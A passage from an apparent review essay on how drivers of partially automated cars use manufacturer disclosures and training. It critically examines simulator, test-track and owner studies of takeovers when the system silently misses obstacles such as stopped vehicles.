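This is the most favourable case, because the driver who reacts faster only just stops. In the cut-out behind the delivery van, where the stopped car is 100 metres away, both drivers crash, one at 54 mph and the other at 61. With 200 metres, both stop easily. Better wording prevents a crash only when the time budget falls between the two reaction times, though it can make some other crashes less severe.

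The calculation also assumes that the 0.3 seconds applies to a silent failure, which is doubtful. The averages mix events with and without an alert. In Itoh's slides, response time starts at the car's alert, which is absent in a silent failure. If the published averages use the same measure, they show how quickly drivers respond to an alert after different briefings, not how quickly they respond to an object the car has missed.

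The overall success rates are also compatible with a large benefit from scene descriptions in silent failures, a small one, or none. If three of the nine events were silent and every failure occurred in those three, the success rate in silent events would be 85 percent after scene descriptions and 64 percent after functional ones. If the failures were spread evenly across all nine events, the rates would be 95 and 88 percent.

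### When the car gave no alert

In slides from 2017, Itoh reports separately on one silent event, a pylon left in the lane. Many drivers failed to respond properly to it, whichever description they had heard. Itoh adds that drivers had not been told when the system fails to detect something, and recommends explaining in advance, as concretely as possible, that it may miss objects such as pylons.

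This seems to contradict the appendix, in which half of the drivers heard that the system "cannot recognize static objects on the road". Most likely, the drivers heard that static objects are a limit of the system, like fog and junctions, and half of them also heard that an alert might sometimes fail. But nobody told them that the alert would fail for static objects. A driver could remember both facts and still wait for an alert at the pylon, because the alert had come for fog and at the junction.

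The team's next experiment made that connection explicit. SIP-adus' *FY2017 Report* (2018, in Japanese) describes a simulator test of partial automation in which researchers randomly divided 30 drivers aged 60 or over into two groups of 15. The researchers told both groups that they were responsible for safety, that the system might fail without a message, and that they had to keep monitoring it. They also gave one group an example: the system might not detect small objects on the road, including pylons, the car might hit them if the driver did nothing, and the driver would have to steer around them.

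The drivers then met nine events in a fixed order, three of them silent:

| Silent event | Crashes with the example | Crashes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pylon in the lane (2nd event) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Cardboard box in the lane (5th) | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder (8th) | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 2 of 45 | 8 of 45 |

Seven drivers, all in the group without the example, drove into the object without intervening. They had been told minutes earlier that a message might not come. In interviews, they said they had expected the system to cope or had been waiting for a message, much like the Volvo drivers who watched the object approach.

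The two groups had the same duty to monitor and the same warning about missing messages. They differed only in whether they had been told what the car might miss and what would happen if it did. This comparison, which the Volvo experiments lacked, is the best evidence so far that telling drivers about a detection blind spot can prevent crashes.

However, the statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the report. SIP-adus gives the informed group's total as one crash, but the rows in its table add up to two. The published p-value of 0.014 matches one crash; with two, it would be about 0.04. The test also treats three events faced by the same person as independent. Counting drivers instead of events avoids this problem. If drivers in both groups had been equally likely never to intervene, a split of seven to none would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. But the researchers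 had not specified this measure in advance, and the sample was only 30 people.

The report also does not give the car's speed or how long the drivers could see each object, so we cannot tell whether the informed drivers would have been quick enough on a motorway. Drivers who took over later tended to steer more sharply, which could cause a different crash on a real road.

The example apparently did not make drivers much more likely to intervene unnecessarily. Nine people intervened in events that required no action, five with the example and four without. SIP-adus attributes these interventions to distrust caused by the warning, which both groups heard, that a message might not come.

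### Does a pylon teach drivers about a stopped car?

No carmaker can describe every object that its sensors might miss, so it matters whether drivers generalize from an example to other objects. SIP-adus concludes that they do, because the informed drivers also avoided the cardboard box. But their briefing had mentioned "small objects on the road, including pylons", which already covers a box in the lane, so they did not have to generalize very far.

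The stopped vehicle was a better test, and it showed no benefit. One informed driver hit it and no uninformed driver did. This does not prove that the pylon example failed to prepare drivers for other obstacles, because the informed drivers could not have had fewer collisions than a group that had none. The stopped vehicle was the eighth event, and by then the uninformed drivers had already met a pylon and a box that the car had missed, and several had hit one of them. That experience had probably taught them about the limit that their briefing left out. To find out whether a warning about pylons prepares people for a broken-down car, the researchers would have had to present the stopped vehicle first.

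The 2019 experiment offers some indirect support for carry-over. Five of the eight kinds of event were new to the drivers, yet the drivers who had heard scenes intervened safely in 95 percent of cases. Even if all their failures had occurred in the new events, they would have handled about nine in ten of those safely. Most of the new events came with an alert, though, so drivers had a prompt to act whether or not the situation was familiar.

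If a car fails to detect stopped vehicles, the safest conclusion is that the warning should mention them. Carmakers can do this because they know their sensors. SIP-adus' *Human Factor / Experimental Demonstration / HMI FY2017 Report*, an English summary of the same work, says that the obstacles a system is likely to overlook can be identified in advance, and recommends telling users about them.

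### Why a scene may be easier to use

To use a functional description, a driver has to reason from it while driving. A driver who has been told that the system cannot recognise static objects must see a row of pylons, classify them as static objects, infer that the car has not registered them, and conclude that it will neither slow down nor sound an alarm. With a scene description, the driver only has to recognise the scene. Itoh similarly writes that ordinary drivers who hear that the car cannot steer without visible lane markings find it hard to imagine when they would need to step in.

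The same is true of technical labels. In the project's 2017 survey of 2,084 people, only 5 percent said they correctly understood the term "level of driving automation", and 45 percent had never heard of it. Most buyers therefore would not learn what their own role is from being told that a car has Level 2 automation.

It also matters whether the instruction is about the car or the driver. Itoh describes another experiment, with 22 or 23 drivers for each combination of instructions, in which the automation broke down and requested a takeover, with nothing on the road to explain why. Drivers who had been told beforehand that they might have to take over while the system was in use put their hands on the wheel more than a second sooner than those who had been told that it might malfunction. Itoh concludes that explaining what will happen to the system is not enough, and that drivers need to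 be told that they will have to take over.

By these standards, even Tesla's warning about cut-outs could be better. It describes a scene, but its subject is the cruise control rather than the driver. A warning closer to the Tsukuba briefing would be: "If the car ahead swerves around a broken-down vehicle, your car may not brake or warn you. You must brake or steer." None of these experiments tested such a sentence at motorway speed.

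Giving drivers examples of takeover situations may have a drawback, which appeared when the team moved to a test track in 2017. Drivers in a Tesla heard a spoken request to take over, with nothing on the road to explain it. Those who knew only what the request meant began steering after 1.45 seconds on average, while those who had also heard the examples took 1.83 seconds. SIP-adus suggests that the second group compared the road with the examples before acting. At 75 mph, a delay of 0.38 seconds can mean hitting an obstacle at 32 mph instead of stopping before it.

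However, the two groups were not well matched. The slower one was about ten years older on average and had twice as many men as women, whereas the other had nearly twice as many women as men. The difference was also only borderline statistically significant. If the effect is real, it concerns unexplained alarms. A driver who gets no alarm while approaching a visible broken-down car has no reason to search for a cause.

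### Taking over without avoiding the obstacle

In 2018 the team tested prior information in a real car with Level 3 functions on a test track. The car drove at 30 km/h and issued its request 6 seconds before each event, while the drivers were doing the search task. SIP-adus' *FY2018 Results Report* (2019, in Japanese) covers 32 drivers in their twenties to fifties and 24 aged 65 to 79.

Half of the drivers in each age group heard only that the system might stop working and that they would then have to drive. The other half also learned what the request looked and sounded like, and heard two examples, roadworks and a sensor problem. Two of the events involved obstacles:

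| Event and drivers | Took over: basic briefing | Took over: full briefing | Avoided obstacle: basic briefing | Avoided obstacle: full briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks, younger | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Roadworks, older | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Broken-down car, younger | 2 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Broken-down car, older | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

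The full briefing had a very large effect on whether drivers took over, but the examples may not have caused it, because the same drivers had also learned to recognise the request. Someone who has never seen the orange light or heard the sound may not know that they are a request to take over.

The gap between taking over and avoiding the obstacle matters more for stopped vehicles. Of the 22 fully briefed drivers who took over before the broken-down car, only 10 avoided it. The other 12 had control of the car and enough time to stop, but did not respond to what was in front of them. A car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in less than 5 metres under hard braking, and the request to take over came about 50 metres before the event.

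The props may explain much of this. For safety and ethical reasons, the researchers put a warning triangle and some warning lights in the lane instead of a real car, and many drivers may not have recognised these as an obstacle. The roadworks had two signs and were easier to identify, and the briefing had mentioned them. All five younger drivers who avoided the "car" had already driven through the roadworks, so they may have learned there to treat the lights as an obstacle. A real broken-down car would be much easier to recognise, but the result is still a reason not to count every takeover as a success.

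On the test track, drivers with the basic briefing hardly improved over nine or ten requests, whereas those in the simulator did. When drivers on the track did nothing, an experimenter in the car eventually stopped it without explaining why, so they never learned that they had made a mistake. In the simulator, the car crashed. Owners on real roads get feedback more like that on the test track, since misplaced trust usually has no consequence.

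Three companies then ran similar tests with their own cars. According to SIP-adus' *Human Factor / Experimental Demonstration / HMI FY2018 Report*, 8 of 12 fully briefed drivers avoided the obstacle at the first company, 6 of 9 at the second and 5 of 14 at the third. Across all three, only 4 of 32 drivers given the basic briefing avoided it. SIP-adus attributes the third company's poorer result to its drivers not having been allowed to hear the spoken request in advance.

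### Short drives and frequent failures

Drivers in the Tsukuba simulator experiments were in an unusual position because they had good reason to expect trouble and were likely to still remember the briefing. In the 2019 experiment, three out of four drives required a takeover, and in the experiment with the pylon and the box, the first silent failure was the second event. The Volvo drivers, who crashed more often, had first sat through half an hour of faultless automation.

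The older drivers at Tsukuba were told exactly what the car would miss and what would happen if they did nothing. That wording may explain their better result, but so may differences in the length of the drive, the frequency of failures, the vehicle and the participants. Itoh acknowledges that the results come from short drives in a fixed simulator and need confirmation in real cars. Later track tests provided some confirmation, but only for events with a takeover request. Nobody in the project repeated the pylon event, which came without a takeover request, on a track or after a long uneventful drive.

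The team did test how long drivers retained what they had learned. Seventy-two people practised takeovers in a simulator in 2018. Beforehand, some learned only that they might have to take over, while the others also learned what the request looked like. When they returned about two months later, the researchers did not repeat the explanation. Both groups responded faster to a lane closure that required a takeover than 18 newcomers who had just heard about the request and some example situations.

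Practice seems to have made up for the less detailed briefing. In the first session, when the system suddenly failed with no visible cause, 83 percent of the drivers who had not learned to recognise the request to take over failed to do so before the automation switched off, compared with 22 percent of those who had. Two months later, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how quickly they took over after such a failure. But the car still alerted them each time, so we cannot tell from the retest whether they would have remembered an object that the car misses without alerting them.

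## What drivers keep from manuals and introductions

The drivers at Tsukuba heard about a few situations and met them within minutes. Buyers usually get a manual for the whole car and perhaps a salesperson's explanation. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) cites interviews around Boston in which many salespeople for six car brands described driver assistance inadequately or inaccurately. An owner may then drive for months before the car fails in a way the manual describes, and by then may have forgotten the description or stopped believing it.

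### Applying a description to city traffic

Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019), in *Should I take over?*, tested whether the kind of information found in manuals helps drivers decide when to step in. They showed 28 people in a driving simulator videos of a partially automated car driving through a city. One group knew nothing about the system, while the other had received specific information about its functions and limitations. Participants pressed a steering-wheel button whenever they thought the car could not handle a situation and they would have taken over on a real road.

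Before the experiment, the researchers used the system's description to sort the videos into those that required a takeover and those that did not. If the description ruled out a certain kind of junction, for example, a video of such a junction would count as requiring a takeover. A participant could therefore be wrong either by not pressing the button at one of the car's limits or by pressing it when the car could cope.

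The information did not appear to help participants decide correctly, although this method should have favoured the informed group. Its members had read the description that determined the right answers, while the others had to infer the car's abilities from the videos. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that the information had not changed participants' mental models enough, and that owner's manuals may not be sufficient for such systems.

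However, the sample was small. An experiment with 14 people in each of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, meaning that the average informed driver does better than about 86 percent of the uninformed ones. It would probably miss a smaller benefit, which could still matter on the road.

Studies also need to count missed takeovers and needless takeovers separately. Suppose ten of twenty videos require a takeover. One group presses the button in six of those ten and in two of the other ten, while a second group presses it in eight and four. Both groups decide correctly in 14 of the 20 videos, but the second misses half as many failures. If a disclosure makes drivers more cautious, their overall accuracy may not change, even though they are less likely to hit something.

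Pressing a button also shows only what participants thought of the car's abilities. They did not steer or brake, and nothing happened to them if they were late. Because their task was to judge the car, they had more reason to keep thinking about its limits than an owner driving home from work. This probably made the decision easier than it would be in traffic. But a real driver may brake for a hazard out of caution without deciding whether the car could cope, and the button press does not measure that.

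### The same car under two names

Singer and Jenness studied how the way a system is presented affects what drivers believe about it. They taught 90 people to use Cadillac's Super Cruise, a hands-free partial automation system for mapped motorways, but hid its real name. Half of the drivers learned about it as "DriveAssist" and half as "AutonoDrive". Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false.

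The DriveAssist materials emphasised the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials emphasised what the system could do and how much work it saved. A photograph in the DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, but the driver in the AutonoDrive booklet was smiling with hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he came to the limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice.

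Each driver got a booklet, a video or an in-person demonstration, then answered questions about the system. All but two of the 90 understood that they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to act at any time. But the AutonoDrive drivers were more confident that the car would avoid a collision by itself in all eight situations on the questionnaire, which included a slower motorcycle ahead and a deer walking towards the lane. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, reports that they were also more likely to believe the system could detect and respond to a construction worker standing in the road, even though all the training materials had said explicitly that it could not.

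The groups also differed in how many drivers knew that the system does not respond to vehicles behind or beside the car. Depending on the form of training, 80 to 100 percent of DriveAssist drivers knew this, compared with 27 to 80 percent of AutonoDrive drivers.

Nearly everyone remembered the general rule, but many were wrong about particular hazards, as George McGee apparently was about parked cars. Both groups had received the disclosure, but its effect depended on the name, pictures and tone that came with it. This is a problem for any carmaker that prints an accurate warning in the manual but advertises the system as nearly self-driving. The researchers changed the name, pictures and tone together, so we can't tell which mattered most. They also didn't include a group that heard nothing about the limitations, which would have shown how much the disclosure helped even in the AutonoDrive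 version.

The drivers then used the system for about 35 minutes on a motorway in Maryland and answered many of the same questions again. Many of the differences between the two groups persisted and some grew, although Singer and Jenness had expected experience to bring the groups closer together. Where confidence changed significantly, it rose. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high rose from 27 percent before the drive to 62 percent afterwards.

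AutonoDrive drivers even became more confident that the system could handle heavy snow. The drives took place between August and October, so the drivers had almost certainly not seen it operate in such conditions. They seem to have treated half an hour of good performance on an ordinary motorway as evidence of how the system would perform in conditions they had not experienced. If drivers reason about stopped vehicles in the same way, each uneventful trip would make the warning about them less effective.

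Almost all of this evidence is about what drivers believed, not how they took back control. Nobody had to brake or steer for an object that the car had missed. The researchers timed one takeover, near the end of the mapped road, where the system handed back control without advance notice by beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take 5 seconds or longer to respond, and a car at 60 mph travels 134 metres in 5 seconds. Drivers who had received an in-person demonstration rated their training as the most useful but were the least likely to respond promptly. All these drivers had an alarm to react to, so we cannot infer from their response times how they would have handled a silent failure.

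In an experiment cited by Singer and Jenness, Körber and colleagues (2018) gave drivers in a German simulator an introduction to conditional automation that either promoted or lowered trust. Drivers whose introduction promoted trust looked away from the road more, responded more slowly when the car handed back control in a critical situation, and were more likely to crash. An introduction can therefore change what drivers do as well as what they say, at least within the same session. But this one changed their general trust in the car, which is different from telling them about a specific thing the car cannot detect.

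### What experience corrects

A single drive does not show what happens to a description over weeks of use. In an experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. Each group of 17 then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, gives these results:

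| Description | Trust over the three drives | Awareness of problem situations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Present from the start |
| Real problems left out | Fell steadily, with no recovery | Appeared after the first encounter |
| Problems added that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Faded by the second drive |

Whatever the drivers had read, their mental models moved with use towards those of the group given the correct description. Drivers can therefore unlearn what a misleading manual taught them, provided that the car's failures are common and mild enough to learn from.

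The last column is based on drivers' behavior rather than a questionnaire. Drivers worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and Beggiato assumed that they would spend less time on it when they expected trouble. Those who had read the correct description cut back on the task in situations where the cruise control might fail. Those who had not read about the problems cut back only on later drives, after the car had surprised them.

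This is encouraging for disclosure, because the informed drivers became more careful before the car had ever failed. The San Antonio driver needed the same caution, to leave the map alone when there might be something in the lane that his car would ignore. But caution of this kind shows readiness, and does not show whether the informed drivers would have braked sooner. They also met the problems within a 56-kilometre drive, not after months of ownership.

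In this experiment, warnings about problems that never occurred lowered trust only at first, whereas leaving out real problems did lasting damage to it. Carmakers may worry that a long list of failures will put people off the system, but Beggiato concludes that the more information drivers get, the better in the long run. The Tsukuba researchers found that drivers took over more successfully after hearing a few typical situations than after hearing all of them. Both findings could be right, because drivers can accept a long list of warnings and still find it hard to use when they have seconds to act.

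### Limits that drivers never meet

The drivers given the exaggerated description gradually stopped expecting the problems that had not occurred. This may have been sensible, because a driver who reads that the car struggles in a certain situation and then sees it cope there is right to worry less. But a driver who has never approached a stopped vehicle at 75 mph has learned nothing about how the car would respond, and loses useful information by forgetting the warning.

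A second experiment is closer to this case because its drivers read about real limitations. For *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues recruited 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control and had them read the relevant sections of the owner's manual, which many owners never do. The participants then drove a real car over the same route ten times in two months. Limitations they did not experience on the road tended to disappear from their mental models.

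Fifteen people on one route is a small sample, but newer research points to the same conclusion. *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025) reports on 29 people who used Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a conditional automation system, on a German motorway. They answered questions before receiving any information, after a short instructional video and after the drive. The researchers separately assessed how accurate the drivers' knowledge was and how much of the system it covered.

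The video made the drivers' knowledge more accurate and more complete. After the drive, it was more accurate still but less complete, particularly for limitations they had not encountered. The study had no group that waited as long without driving, so we can't tell whether the drive caused this loss or the drivers would have forgotten anyway. Either way, the loss appeared after one drive, compared with two months in Beggiato's road study. It also fits the result at AstaZero, where most drivers trusted the car to handle an object only half an hour after the briefing.

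Drivers also settle into their view of a system quickly. In the road study, learning and trust followed the power law of learning, in which the amount still to be learned after n sessions is proportional to

n^(−b)

where b sets the speed of learning. If b were 0.5, for example, the remaining amount would shrink by 29 percent between the first and second sessions, but by only 9 percent between the fifth and sixth. Beggiato's drivers levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel.

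Few drivers will meet a rare hazard in that time. Suppose an owner driving at motorway speed comes upon a stopped vehicle in the lane at random, on average once every 200 hours of driving. The probability of meeting none in the first 3.5 hours is e^(−3.5/200), or 98 percent. Almost every owner would form a settled view of the car without seeing how it responds to a stopped vehicle.

Forgetting makes this worse. Suppose that a driver meets the hazard once every M hours on average, and that half of the drivers who remember the warning forget it within each H hours of driving. The share who still remember it when they first meet the hazard is

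1 / (1 + 0.69 × M/H)

With M at 200 hours and H at 20, only 13 percent of drivers remember the warning. If the hazard came up every 20 hours instead, 59 percent would. These percentages are only an illustration, because no experiment has measured H for a warning about stopped vehicles. But the formula shows why the same paragraph in a manual can work for a common limitation and fail for a rare one. When a hazard is rare, drivers have to remember the warning for longer, with fewer encounters on the road to remind them.

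Beggiato therefore recommends reminding drivers of the limitations periodically, for example on the car's display. In the illustration, if a reminder every 10 hours fully restored the memory, an average of 85 percent of drivers would remember the warning, however rare the hazard. Real reminders would work less well, since people learn to dismiss messages that never seem to matter. Practice is another possible remedy, because it lets drivers experience limitations they rarely encounter on the road.

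### New owners after six months

Beggiato's participants drove on routes the researchers had chosen. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed people in Iowa who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Thirty-seven owners took the same test six times in about six months. The test had 8 questions about what such a system does and 15 about its limitations, including whether it might fail to detect stopped vehicles in the lane.

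| | At the start | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on functions | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct on limitations | 57.5% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in own answers | 70.6% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

The new owners knew what the system was for but not where it failed. Twelve of the 15 questions about limitations were true or false, so someone who guessed at those and got the rest wrong would score 40 percent on average. The owners began at 57.5 percent. After six months they got about one and a quarter more questions right, a gain small enough to be chance. Even that gain may overstate how much they learned from driving, because taking the same test six times could have prompted some of them to look up the answers.

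The owners' confidence increased much more clearly. Nearly all of their improvement on limitations came in the first eight weeks, but their confidence kept rising for the remaining four months, so experience seems to have made them surer of what they already believed.

Carney and colleagues also sorted the owners by their final scores and confidence. The largest of the four groups, 12 of the 37 owners, averaged 67 percent in score and 90 percent in confidence. Their confidence had risen by 18.5 percentage points since the start of the study, while their scores had fallen slightly. Sorting people by their final scores exaggerates how differently the groups developed, because anyone who happened to do badly on the last test looks like a poor learner. Even so, about a third of the owners finished the study confident in their answers although, on average, they got a third of them wrong.

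These people are a better guide to ordinary drivers than the Autopilot enthusiasts Nordhoff interviewed, who knew in detail where their cars performed poorly. These drivers also had a simpler system, which controlled only speed and distance, so they still had to steer. Owners of partial automation have more to learn, and because the car also steers, they have fewer reasons to keep watching the road.

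### Does knowing more make drivers faster?

Even if drivers kept all of this knowledge, it would help them take back control in time only if it changed how soon they act. *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers’ Mental Models, Attitudes* (2024) describes a simulator experiment that measured both drivers' knowledge and how soon they acted. The researchers told some of their 45 participants about every limitation they would meet in a 30-minute drive with partial and conditional automation, and told the others about only one in three. They did the same with the requirements for switching the system on.

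The less informed drivers needed the whole drive to reach the level of knowledge the others started with. Complete information also improved how drivers relied on the automation, but it had no effect on how quickly or how well they took over.

With about 22 drivers in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. If the drivers received takeover requests, these may also have hidden a benefit, since naming specific objects at Tsukuba helped most clearly in events without an alert. Still, a researcher who tested only the drivers' knowledge would have called this briefing a success, and evaluations like that are still common. In *Learning the Limits* (2026), Schwindt-Drews, Abendroth and Loch randomly assigned 36 people to a video with or without the system's limitations, a good design for isolating the effect of disclosure. They then assessed accuracy, confidence,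 distrust, usefulness and satisfaction, but not takeovers.

Some evidence connects drivers' knowledge of a system with how they respond when it fails. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared people who already used the system with people who did not. Among the users, their mental model of the system influenced how they reacted when the cruise control failed, but trust had no effect. Every driver who crashed in Volvo's experiments reported high trust, but they gave that rating afterwards and it concerned one particular object. A driver can trust a system in general and still know that it will miss a stopped car, so a rating of general trust may be a poor predictor of how the driver will respond to the next failure.

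Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had only 26 participants and studied knowledge that users already had. Owners who make the effort to understand their cruise control may also be more careful drivers. If so, giving the same information to everyone else would help less than the result suggests.

Carney and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested 27 of their new owners in a simulator after the six months. The owners drove with adaptive cruise control, which failed three times without warning. In one failure, the vehicle ahead changed lanes at 65 mph, revealing a slow motorcycle, and the car did not respond to it but accelerated towards its set speed of 70 mph. In another, a similar lane change revealed roadworks. In the third, the vehicle ahead drifted towards the hard shoulder and the system lost track of it.

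Owners who had scored higher on the final test did not respond significantly faster in any of the three events. The researchers then added drivers from an earlier experiment, whom they had screened and trained so that one group understood the system well and the other poorly. In this larger sample, drivers with higher scores responded faster in all three events. But much of that link could come from the difference between the two added groups, who had also received different training, so the result does not show that an owner who learns a few more facts from a manual will brake sooner.

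Comparing the groups is more informative about experience. When the vehicle ahead drifted aside, the owners responded about as fast as the well-trained drivers and faster than the poorly informed ones. When the lane change revealed the motorcycle, the well-trained drivers were significantly faster than the owners. Six months of driving may have taught the owners how the system loses a vehicle it is following, which may happen fairly often, but not that it can miss one that suddenly comes into view. With only three events, the pattern could also be due to chance. But the motorcycle event, in which the owners were slower than the well-trained drivers, is the most similar of the three to a stopped car behind a delivery van.

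## Training and practice with system limits

Drivers can practice recognizing a system's limits as well as read about them. In practice sessions, they see the road from the driver's seat, decide whether the car can handle the situation, and find out immediately if they were wrong. A manual doesn't give this feedback, and ordinary driving seldom does, because drivers rarely encounter situations such as a stopped vehicle in their lane.

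### Fourteen scenes on a computer

In *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi and Roberts (2020) of the University of Massachusetts Amherst built a rehearsal of this kind and compared it with reading. They randomly assigned 36 licensed drivers, about 22 years old on average, to three groups. One group practised on a computer. Another read the sections of a real owner's manual on partial automation and its limits, knowing that a multiple-choice test would follow. The control group viewed slides about unrelated features, such as parking sensors and hill-start assist, and took a test on those.

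The practice program was a PowerPoint file with 14 scenes. Each scene consisted of seven pictures from the driver's viewpoint, shown for 2 seconds apiece, and trainees clicked a button to switch off the automation if they thought they should take over. In seven scenes they should have done so:

- an S-bend with a parked car
- a junction
- worn lane markings
- a cyclist crossing the road
- a construction zone
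- an oversized lorry sticking out into the lane
- a car swerving in and out of its lane

The other seven scenes called for no action, so trainees could not succeed by clicking every time.

If trainees failed to click when they should have, they got a message explaining why the driver was needed, and then tried again. Those who clicked correctly had to say why, and were told the right reason if theirs was wrong. They then practised in a more complex situation. Researchers call this method 3M, for mistakes, mentoring and mastery, and had already used it to teach people to anticipate hazards in manual driving. One run through all 14 scenes takes just over three minutes, excluding feedback and repeats.

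Immediately afterwards, all three groups drove ten scenarios in a simulator with partial automation. Seven of the ten required a takeover. The takeover times below come from Ebadi's dissertation, *Improving Drivers’ Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (2020):

| Group | Took over successfully | Average time before the hazard | Self-rated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer practice | 91.7% | 7.05 s | 22.0 |
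| Manual extracts | 27.0% | 1.93 s | 15.2 |
| Unrelated slides | 23.7% | 1.83 s | 10.8 |

If the groups were equal in size, the drivers who had practised took over in about 77 of 84 cases, the manual readers in about 23 and the control group in about 20. Forgetting probably does not explain the readers' poor result, because they had read only the relevant pages and had just been tested on them.

The takeover times are harder to interpret. Ebadi concludes that practice also made drivers take over sooner. But the statistical test appears to include a time for every driver in every scenario, even though most drivers in two of the groups usually did not take over. If those cases counted as zero seconds, dividing each average by the success rate gives the average for the drivers who did act:

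- computer practice: 7.05 / 0.917 = 7.7 s
- manual extracts: 1.93 / 0.270 = 7.1 s
- unrelated slides: 1.83 / 0.237 = 7.7 s

On this reading, practice made drivers far more likely to take over but hardly changed when they did so. Seven seconds would be more than enough time in any case, even at 75 mph.

The awareness scores are weaker evidence because they rely on drivers' ratings of themselves. Drivers rated their understanding of each situation (U), the demands on their attention (D) and the attention they had available (S), and the score is U − (D − S). A driver who never noticed a pedestrian behind a parked lorry has no reason to report poor awareness. The manual readers rated themselves higher than the control group did but took over barely more often.

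### What the trained drivers had learned

Drivers who take over seven seconds before a hazard are often responding to earlier cues rather than the hazard itself. In two of the test scenarios, a parked lorry or a row of buildings hid a pedestrian, so drivers who took over early were probably responding to the bend or the junction. Drivers would also need to respond to earlier cues on a motorway, where the first sign of a stopped car may be the vehicle ahead changing lanes.

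The experiment can't show whether the trained drivers had learned specific limits or a simpler rule, such as taking over whenever anything unusual lies ahead. The three scenarios that needed no takeover contained no hazards, and no trained driver took over in them. Ebadi and Roberts take this as a sign that the training had not made people oversensitive, but a driver following the simpler rule wouldn't have taken over either. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed scenarios with something that looks dangerous but the car can handle, such as a moving vehicle ahead that slows down.

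The test also closely resembled the training. All seven hazards had a counterpart among the practice scenes, and the construction zone and the oversized lorry were almost the same in both. The trainers listed stopped vehicles that the car has never detected as moving under stationary objects. Both the practice scene and the test scenario for that category were a construction zone, so nobody had to respond to a stopped car in the lane.

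Unlike reading, practice used pictures, gave feedback and repeated the difficult scenes, and any of these might have produced the benefit. Trainees may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, because they had to click the automation off repeatedly. Still, the gap is so wide that practice very likely had a real effect on young drivers, at least for the next hour.

Reading can work better than it did here. The well-trained drivers in Carney and colleagues' simulator experiment took over fastest, and they had learned from material based on an owner's manual, as DeGuzman (2023) notes in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. But the researchers had also screened those drivers for how well they understood the system.

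### Forty-one limits or two crashes

Drivers may not need to learn specific limits if they keep watching the road. In a survey at the University of Toronto, DeGuzman found no significant link between how much experienced users knew about the limits and how far they trusted or meant to rely on the system. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, then compared training on limits with training on the driver's responsibility. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

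Sixty-two people each watched one of two videos, about eight minutes long, that explained what adaptive cruise control and lane keeping do and how far their sensors reach. One, the limits video, then went through 20 situations in which the cruise control might fail and 21 in which the lane keeping might. The other, the responsibility video, showed only two situations. In the first, a driver looking at a phone hits a slower car that has cut in. In the second, the car drifts out of its lane where the markings are missing. The video then replayed each scene with an attentive driver who took over in time.

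Before and after the video, participants watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do if they were using the automation. Half of the clips called for a takeover. Participants watched the same clips again four to nine weeks later. The researchers never told them whether their answers were right.

DeGuzman analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of situation apart from how readily they act. With H as the share of necessary takeovers that a person would make, F as the share of unnecessary ones, and z as the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the two measures are

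d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose one driver would take over in 84 percent of the clips that call for it and 16 percent of those that don't, while a second driver would do so in 93 and 31 percent. Both have a d′ of 2, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds of clip apart. The second driver catches more failures only because they take over more often in general, which is why their c is −0.5 and the first driver's is 0.

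Viewers' d′ did not differ significantly between the two videos. People who had never used such systems improved after either video and were still better at the follow-up, whereas experienced users did not improve significantly. Since everyone saw a video, some of the newcomers' improvement may have come from having seen the clips before rather than from the videos. Both videos also lowered trust in the car for the clips that called for a takeover, and that trust was still lower at the follow-up.

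The limits video made people more ready to take over whether or not they needed to, though this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. DeGuzman treats this readiness as a drawback, but it could be an advantage when a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at high speed, because an unnecessary takeover usually does little harm and a missed one can be fatal.

The long list may also put people off. Among newcomers who watched it, 44 percent were less interested in using the systems afterwards, compared with 13 percent in each of the other groups. However, the link between the training and the loss of interest was not statistically significant. Two newcomers said they would not use the systems at all, which would protect them from the blind spots but also deprive them of any safety benefit.

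### The same question in a simulator

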